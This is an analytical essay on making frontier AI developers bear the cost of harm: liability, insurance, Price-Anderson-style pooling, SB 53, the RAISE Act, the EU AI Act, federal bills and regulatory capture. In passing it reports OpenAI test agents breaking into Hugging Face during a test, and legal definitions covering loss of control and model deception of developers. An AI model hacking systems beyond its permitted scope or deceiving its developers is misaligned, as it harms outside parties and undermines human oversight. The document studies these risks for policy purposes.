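Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay everything a court orders it to pay. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such companies take too little care and engage in too many dangerous activities. Negligence has an advantage over strict liability here because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. In the example, strict liability gives the developer enough reason to install the safeguard only if it has at least $60 billion to lose. Under negligence, $30 billion would be enough if courts treated the safeguard as part of proper care, because installing it would remove the whole 1% risk of having to pay.

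Some frontier developers can now pay for very large accidents. Using figures from mid-2025, Trout (2025) judged in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that a $20 billion liability could bankrupt many AI start-ups but not Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. A year later, Anthropic could also have paid that amount, as it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. But no developer could pay for the worst cases. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, eight times Anthropic's market value on its first day of trading, and a developer's shares would collapse after a disaster of that size.

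Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurer, doubts that a lack of assets is the main problem. Trout expects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave much as they do now if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash against a major accident, because the race for customers and founders' overconfidence matter more. The simple model also leaves out the future profits a company would lose in bankruptcy, which give it another reason to be careful. These points weaken the case for relying on liability alone. But if competition makes developers careless, liability still helps, because it makes carelessness more expensive for every developer that a country's courts can reach.

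### Harm that never leads to a payment

Victims also have to show who harmed them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish this "disappearing defendant" problem from a defendant's inability to pay. If criminals use a copied AI model to attack a hospital, the hospital may never learn which model it was, or be able to prove that the attack would have failed without it. Suppose that victims of the $100 billion harm could prove their case only one time in four. The safeguard would then save even the richest developer only $125 million. Courts could correct for this by quadrupling damages, but that would make the inability to pay worse, because few companies could pay $400 billion.

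Some catastrophes might leave no working court to sue in. Liability also can't cover some indirect effects of competition. LawAI notes that one company's progress may lead its rivals to move faster and take less care, but that making the first company pay for the harm its rivals cause would be neither fair nor practical.

### Making the developer face more of the cost

#### Punitive damages for near misses

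Weil's best-known proposal, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would collect some of the money before a catastrophe happens. A developer that caused a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse would pay punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victims' losses.

In the example, a developer with $20 billion to lose ignores the other $80 billion of harm, which at a 1% risk is $800 million of expected harm. Suppose the same weakness also has a 20% chance of causing a minor incident, such as a break-in at another company. If a court would award $4 billion in punitive damages for the minor incident, the developer expects to pay $800 million in punitive damages, which equals the expected harm it ignores. A safeguard that halves both risks now saves it an expected $400 million in punitive damages and $100 million in ordinary ones,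 so it installs the safeguard.

The court would have to estimate the chance and size of a disaster that did not happen, and American law currently tightly limits punitive damages. A developer might also find a way to prevent the minor incidents without making the disaster less likely. In the example, this would save it $800 million and leave the public with fewer warnings. Weil acknowledges this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and would make the award depend heavily on how far preventing the small harm also prevents the large one. The proposal also does nothing about disasters that happen without a near miss first.

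#### Bonds

A regulator could instead make developers arrange in advance for money to cover the harm. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a regular fee for taking the risk. If a defined catastrophe happens, the money goes towards the losses instead of back to the investors. The bonds make the developer more careful only if investors charge careful developers a lower fee.

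A simpler rule would require developers to have a minimum amount of their own assets. Shavell objects that this shuts out companies that could pay for the expected harm but not for the actual harm. A company with the safeguard causes an expected harm of $500 million a year, which it may well be able to afford, but hardly any company could set aside $100 billion to cover the actual harm.

#### Compulsory insurance

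A developer with $20 billion to lose would not choose to insure against a $100 billion harm, because four fifths of the premium would cover losses that it could otherwise leave to the victims. A law could require it to buy the insurance, and the effect would then depend on what the insurer can observe about the developer. In the table, premiums are assumed to equal the expected harm.

| Developer | What the safeguard saves it ($ million) | Does it pay $300 million for the safeguard? |
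|---|---|---|
| Can pay for all the harm | 500 | Yes |
| Can lose $20 billion, uninsured | 100 | No |
| Fully insured, insurer can check the safeguard | 500 | Yes |
| Fully insured, insurer cannot check it | 0 | No |

If the insurer can check whether the developer has installed the safeguard, installing it lowers the premium from $1 billion to $500 million. Otherwise the premium is the same either way, and the insured developer no longer has even its own $20 billion at risk. Compulsory insurance can therefore make a developer less careful than it would be with no insurance. Shavell found that this is most likely when safety depends on how people behave rather than on equipment that an inspector can see, which is true of much of AI safety.

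### Whether insurers would be stricter than auditors

In the AI Frontiers essay that LawAI republished in August 2026, Weil argued against letting developers hire their own certifiers. Weil thinks insurers would check more carefully because their own money is at stake. An insurer has to pay claims if it is too lenient and loses clients to competitors if it is too strict, so it gains most by being accurate. It also has a reason to keep monitoring the developer after selling the policy, and can make continued cover conditional on fixing problems. The government would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, so it would not need to judge AI models itself.

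This argument has some historical support. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because they needed to know which electrical equipment could start fires in the buildings they insured. Car insurers fund the institute that crash-tests American cars.

Insurance against cyberattacks is a less encouraging precedent. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding good security. The insurers enforced their requirements inconsistently, and arguably helped to finance the criminals by reimbursing ransoms, even though they had their own money at stake. Weil accepts that an insurer's financial stake is not sufficient, and wants developers to keep paying part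 of each loss themselves.

Insurers also have little data on AI losses. CSIS lists losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, in a case over an airline's chatbot, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before they had data on satellite losses, and that they need only a price at which they are willing to offer coverage. They would charge more when a risk was unclear, so a developer could lower its premium by being more open. This is a good answer for harms that happen fairly often, but it is weaker for rare catastrophes, because an insurer could charge the wrong price for decades without finding out.

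Weil concedes that premiums would hardly reflect the most extreme risks, because such harm would bankrupt the insurer too, so it has no more at stake than an auditor. The essay therefore recommends that insurers disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and that the government keep watching the risks insurers can't cover.

Trout's design tries to avoid several of these weaknesses. A law would require a few large developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably with a single specialised insurer that they owned jointly. Having only one insurer would prevent developers from shopping around for a lenient one. Trout would also forbid developers to rely only on a captive, which is an insurance company that a single developer owns. A captive pays claims with its owner's money, so it gives no outsider a reason to check the developer. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic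 have both explored captives.

### What insurers sold in 2026

Several companies sold AI insurance in 2026, but in small amounts.

| Insurer | What it covers | Most it will pay per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI model performing worse than agreed | $50 million |
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents that pass its safety standard, with tests every quarter | $50 million |
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false answers and breaches of regulations | $25 million |

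By October 2025, OpenAI had reportedly arranged insurance cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, a fifth of the amount of Anthropic's copyright settlement. The head of the AI insurer Testudo said in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

These limits seriously weaken the argument that insurers will make developers reduce catastrophic risk. If the most an insurer can lose is $50 million, cutting the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5% saves it $250,000 on average, so it will not offer a discount large enough to pay for a $300 million safeguard. It may still insist on cheaper precautions against smaller losses, such as better containment of models during tests, and Weil argues that many of these precautions also make disasters less likely.

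Trout regards $20 billion as about the most cover that commercial insurers could provide, and even that would not be enough in the example. The cover and the developer's own $20 billion would put $40 billion at stake, and the safeguard would save $200 million.

Insurers keep their limits low partly because many customers could suffer losses at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses use the same model and each has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, an insurer covering all of them pays about $100 million every year. If one fault in the model would cause all the losses together, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of a hundred. The average is the same, but the insurer needs enough money to cover the year when every customer loses at once.

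Many insurers were removing AI from ordinary business policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 filed to add AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. One insurer, Berkley, excludes claims arising from "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. AIG has permission to exclude AI but said it had no plans to do so. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect fears about uninsurable AI to prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market is growing. They may be right about everyday errors, but if a government had required tens of billions of dollars of cover in 2026, developers would have found nobody selling it.

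### The nuclear precedent

The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out how much money is available for the victims of one accident.

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $500 million |
| Payments of $158 million for each of 95 reactors, collected after the accident | $15.0 billion |
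| A possible 5% surcharge on those payments | About $0.8 billion |
| Total | About $16.3 billion |

Operators must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims don't have to prove negligence. In return, the act caps the industry's liability at the total, and Congress decides whether to pay for anything more. The private insurance is cheap, at about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The worst American accident so far, at Three Mile Island, cost the insurers about $71 million, so the industry has never had to make the shared payments.

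Critics call the cap on nuclear liability a subsidy. The Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. Liability for a similar accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion.

The act compensates victims much better than it deters carelessness. After an accident, the owner of the reactor at fault pays the same $166 million as the owner of every other reactor, about 1% of the total. The owner at fault would also lose its plant, but the main outside pressure on it to be careful comes from a regulator that can close the plant and from the industry's own inspectors.

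Weil suggests a version for AI in which every frontier developer would pay a share of any catastrophe that one of them caused, giving each a reason to care about its rivals' safety. Five developers could provide $20 billion by promising $4 billion each, which the largest could afford. To keep the deterrent, the law should require the responsible developer to pay from its own assets before the others pay anything.

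CSIS points out that nuclear reactors are at known sites and have a single regulator, while a faulty AI model could harm thousands of businesses at once. Congress would have to define an AI catastrophe in advance. After a 2017 cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed for years whether a war exclusion applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion.

### Whether certification should stop lawsuits

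Some legislators want to shield developers from lawsuits if a licensed private verifier, called an IVO, has certified them. California's SB 813, which failed, would have done this. An Ohio bill, still in committee in August 2026, would require courts to presume that a certified developer was not liable for the kinds of harm the IVO had checked for. A victim could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of serious wrongdoing, such as lying to the IVO. Connecticut's pilot, which starts in July 2027, lets developers use certification only as evidence.

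Supporters say that legal protection gives developers a reason to volunteer for checks. CSIS also expects IVOs to help insurers by showing them what their customers are doing. This is a serious argument for AI safety advocates, since compulsory insurance backfires when insurers can't see how their customers behave. But Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, paid for the CSIS report.

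Weil objects that a shield replaces a broad reason to reduce risk with a narrow reason to do whatever earns the certificate. If the IVO's standard left out the $300 million safeguard, a fully shielded developer would save nothing by installing it. CSIS answers that an insurer relying on a certificate still has its own money at stake. That is true only to the extent that victims can still sue, because an insurer pays nothing when its customer isn't liable. Connecticut's approach avoids most of this problem. Another option is to reward certification with lower premiums, which would attract developers without taking anything away from victims.

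### Liability alongside regulation

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees, arguing that liability directly addresses the risks that developers impose on other people. Weil's argument is strongest for harms that victims can trace and a developer can pay for. For larger harms, even some supporters of liability want more than liability alone. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends strict liability and compulsory insurance for frontier developers but calls them "not a substitute for regulation".

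Shavell's analysis explains why liability and regulation work better together. A regulator could require the $300 million safeguard before release, which would work even if the developer had no assets. But the regulator can only require safeguards it knows about, and under regulation alone, a developer that complies pays nothing for the harm that remains. Liability gives the developer a reason to look for safeguards that the regulator missed.

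## Binding law and developers' influence over it

A regulator can require safeguards only if a law gives it that power. Such a law also binds developers that would never make a voluntary commitment. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". A law makes caution less of a disadvantage, because rivals must follow the same rules. A developer can lobby to change a law but can't revise it itself.

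In 2025, Amodei argued that leading AI developers were already publishing safety information, but that their incentive to do so might change as models became more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

### Laws in California, New York and the EU

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) mostly requires disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and regularly send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company.

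New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. New York also created an office that can add reporting rules without new legislation.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to describe how they do so. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show the European Commission that it complies in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

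| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties start at $500 million in annual revenue | The same | Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU; the strictest duties start at 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No undue delay; the code says 2 to 15 days |
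| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more |
| Main enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

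A developer still controls part of what SB 53 requires, because it writes the framework it must follow. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, and the law did not prevent this. The law also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since violations of a vague one are hard to prove. SB 53 sets no safety standard of its own and gives nobody the power to stop a release.

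The law's definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death, bodily injury or what the law defines as a catastrophe. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so a similar break-in might not qualify. A federal draft of June 2026 defined incidents more broadly, without requiring actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

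*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence before anyone knows which stricter rules would work. The law trusts companies to design their own precautions and lets the government check what they say. This is a reasonable defence of a first law, but a law meant to gather evidence should probably require reports of near misses, because they will be much more common than catastrophes.

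Both state laws identify frontier models by computing power, so a developer that learned to train an equally capable model with less could escape them. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions.

### What the fines would deter

A developer that cares only about money obeys a law if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. The table assumes a 10% chance of detection and one violation.

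| Fine | Amount | Largest gain it deters |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, or a first violation of RAISE | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Later violations of RAISE | $3 million | $300,000 |
| First violation of RAISE before its amendment | $10 million | $1 million |
| EU, for a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue | $1.5 billion | $150 million |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut both of New York's fines by 90%. Even the original fines were far smaller than the $500 million that a delay cost the developer in earlier examples. To deter a gain of that size at a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to be $5 billion. That equals the maximum fines for 5,000 separate violations of SB 53, or the EU's maximum fine for a company with about $167 billion in revenue.

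Small fines may be enough to enforce some of these duties. Anyone can see whether a company has published its framework, so the chance of detection is close to 100%, and writing the document costs little. Secretly skipping a test that the company promised in its framework is much harder to detect and could save far more money, yet SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million for both violations. Bad publicity and the developer's goodwill also discourage violations, so the table understates the total deterrent, though it probably gives a fair idea of what the fines contribute.

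On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He alleged that the company had created a public nuisance and broken the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. The state's two claims rest on broad laws that don't mention AI, which shows that a state can sue an AI developer without waiting for an AI statute.

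Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Having to give up profits is a weak deterrent when detection is unlikely. A developer that gains $500 million and has a 10% chance of losing it still expects to keep $450 million. A court order to change practices could matter more, because it could require secure test environments regardless of their cost.

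A daily fine works better against open defiance. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would fine companies up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order to slow or shut down a system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Defying such an order would be hard to hide, but a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, nearly seven times the maximum fine. The bill also covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

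### The main federal proposals

Three proposals in Congress would go well beyond the state laws, but none had passed by 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the testing of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
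|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Licensed private verifiers (IVOs) | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | The government can block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards | Developers need approval before each release | Models must meet government safety standards before release or internal use |
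| Status | July version in committee; Trahan outlined a revision in November | Schiff introduced it on 3 December | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against other people. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says that under the bill "Americans’ safety never depends on a company’s promise" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

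Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, although the power to order an emergency halt would begin almost immediately. A developer that produced a new generation of models every four months would complete four generations before the main rules applied.

None of the three would override stricter state laws, though the July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led that version, has not joined the revised one.

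The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump has warned that strict rules would slow the United States down. But Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would largely write his administration's current practice into law, so a veto is not certain.

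### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared frontier models to aeroplanes and argued that the government should be able to block those that fail safety tests. His November essay added limits on the pace of development. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes the five principles he proposed for legislation:

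- Developers would assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of releasing them.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the most advanced models.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones.
- The government could stop the training or use of a model if its capabilities had passed set limits without matching progress on safety.

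Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and developers to remain liable for harm even when they had followed all the rules.

Some critics think this is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded that "blog posts are nice" but "laws are better", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Safety experts in the same article argue that Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Their criticism is persuasive because the fifth principle depends heavily on where the government sets the limits and who decides that safety has caught up. A ban would face the same difficulty, since somebody would still have to decide which systems were too powerful.

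Other critics argued that Amodei's September plan served Anthropic's interests, and the same criticism could be made of parts of his November plan. He wants to block chip shipments to China and act against distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. Both would help Anthropic against cheaper competitors. They also have a safety purpose, because distilled copies may lack the original's safeguards and a longer American lead would leave more time for caution.

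Amodei's positions on liability and state law are harder to explain by self-interest. A company trying to protect itself would ask for a shield from lawsuits in return for following the rules. It would also want a single rulebook. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* still supported "surgical" preemption, in which a federal law would replace state rules on the specific safety matters it covered, but by November Amodei had accepted that states could be stricter on safety as well. Still, supporting a strict bill carries little risk if the bill is unlikely to pass, so Anthropic's position will be better evidence of its motives if a strict bill comes close to a vote.

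### Bootleggers and Baptists

Trump was right that industries rarely ask for regulation that could bankrupt them, but companies have often called for regulation that would hurt their competitors more than themselves. The economist Bruce Yandle explained this in a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason for the law, and the bootleggers could quietly help the politicians who passed it.

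A rule may still be good when some of its supporters have commercial motives, but those supporters often influence its details. In the late 1970s, American environmental groups and producers of high-sulphur coal both backed rules that made new power stations install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. Burning low-sulphur coal could have achieved much of the same benefit at lower cost, but it would have hurt those producers. We should therefore examine each part of an AI bill separately.

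| Provision | Safety reason | Who else might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory audits | Somebody outside the company looks for dangers | Large developers, which can afford them more easily, and the auditors |
| Limits on pace | Safety research has time to catch up | Current leaders, if the limits hold back those behind them |
| Measures against distillation | Fewer copies without safeguards | Developers of closed models |
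| One national rulebook | Clear duties and fewer conflicting rules | Developers that face stricter state laws |

The record on SB 53 fits Yandle's theory fairly well. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters, alongside AI safety groups and labour organisations. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while three other business groups opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the law placed little extra burden on it and made less open rivals publish frameworks too. We can therefore infer little about Anthropic's motives from its support.

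Industry also helped to decide what SB 53 left out. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying weakened the law. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that earlier proposals included outside audits and a "kill switch", both of which the final law omits. The main duties that remained were ones that large developers had mostly taken on already, and the law's preamble describes published frameworks as an established industry practice.

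Companies that oppose regulation also have both moral arguments and commercial interests. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade groups supported Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, which would override some state laws for three years, while consumer groups and the labour federation AFL-CIO criticised the override. NetChoice, another trade group, objected that the draft's audits could expose entrepreneurs' trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That risk is real, and the objection is also convenient for companies that do not want to be audited.

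The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions, so legislators should give it little weight until someone with no stake in the outcome has checked it. CCIA had also asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May, but he signed it.

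Developers and their leaders have funded both sides of the debate over AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Leading the Future, which campaigns against strict state laws, has raised more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI publicly called for licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Brockman's donations are his own, so they do not prove that OpenAI has changed its position. The funding gap suggests that, for now, rules that are too weak are a greater danger than rules that shut out small competitors.

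### Protecting the regulator from capture

Regulatory capture extends the problem of motives from developers to regulators. Officials may want to protect the public, but they may also want a bigger budget, a well-paid job in the industry or a victory over China. Nobody can reliably select officials or developers for good motives, so the rules for regulators should also work on people with mixed motives.

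Exempting small companies makes it harder for large ones to use regulation against them. SB 53 imposes its fines only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But revenue is an imperfect measure of danger. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell would count as small, even if it trained one of the world's most capable models. Legislators could add a test based on spending or capability so that such a laboratory would not be exempt.

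Regulators also need enough money and staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to test models before release is only as strong as the testing agency's capacity. A bill by Representative Josh Gottheimer would give the National Security Agency up to 60 days to review a model but let the developer proceed if the agency missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The deadline protects developers from indefinite delay, but a developer could avoid reviews by lobbying to keep the agency short of staff.

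A levy on developers at a rate fixed by law would give the regulator income that does not depend on yearly budget decisions. The rate should not be open to regular negotiation with the companies that pay it. American drug companies pay fees that fund much of the government's review of new medicines, and Congress renews the arrangement every five years after talks between the regulator and the industry. The fees have paid for faster reviews, but the talks give the companies regular influence over how their regulator works.

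Limits on moving between government and industry involve a harder trade-off, because few people understand frontier AI. After working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor joined Anthropic, another joined OpenAI and a third joined the California office that receives incident reports. These moves are not evidence of misconduct, and the state needs such people. But an official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to offend it. A complete ban on such moves would keep many experts out of government. It would be better to bar former officials for a year or two from lobbying their old agency or working on cases they had handled, and to pay officials enough that fewer want to leave.

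Regulators can also serve politicians instead of companies. The US government moved against Anthropic early in 2026 after the company insisted on limits to the military use of its models. A government with the power to block models could use it to punish a developer it disliked or to help one it favoured. In June, Amodei proposed limiting this power to four kinds of risk, including biological weapons and loss of control, with protection against political favouritism. Requiring regulators to publish their reasons and allowing quick appeals to a court would help, and would make it harder for officials to approve a favoured company's model without good evidence.

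### Developers beyond a law's reach

A country can regulate foreign developers that want to sell there. The EU's law applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and New York's covers models that operate in the state. A developer with customers and offices in a place has a lot to lose by disobeying its laws, but one with neither can ignore the fines and keep training a dangerous model at home without ever selling it abroad.

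Open-weight models are even harder to control. A law can stop a domestic developer from publishing a dangerous model, but it can't recall the copies afterwards or stop a foreign developer from publishing one. One House bill would bar Chinese open-weight models from US government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. This could protect government data, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from using the same models to attack a hospital.

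Only an agreement between governments could deal with the source of such models. No higher authority can reliably fine a powerful state, so each one must prefer joining to staying out. In the earlier example, China valued mutual restraint at 1.5 and a race at 2. Other countries could close the gap of 0.5 by offering benefits to members, penalizing states that stayed out, or both. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came to use both. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and its members later set up a fund to help poorer countries comply.

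AI would be a harder case. Companies found affordable substitutes for the chemicals, but the most capable AI has no obvious substitute. Trade restrictions also have less effect on a state as large as the United States or China, and would be very costly for the countries that imposed them.

States with different aims could accept the same terms without agreeing on whose reason was best. One government might join because it feared losing control of AI, another because it feared terrorists, and a third because it was behind and wanted the leader to slow down. The agreement would need inspectors who could detect secret training, and members able to respond before a violator gained a decisive lead. Every member would also have to stop its developers from publishing the weights of dangerous models.

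Governments can regulate before reaching such an agreement. The AI Futures Project put international coordination first in its detailed plan for slowing AI, but has since suggested that it may be good to start with domestic regulation. National rules would give inspectors practice and show other governments what a country was willing to accept. However, Amodei's warning that the United States should not slow down by more than its lead over China would still apply.
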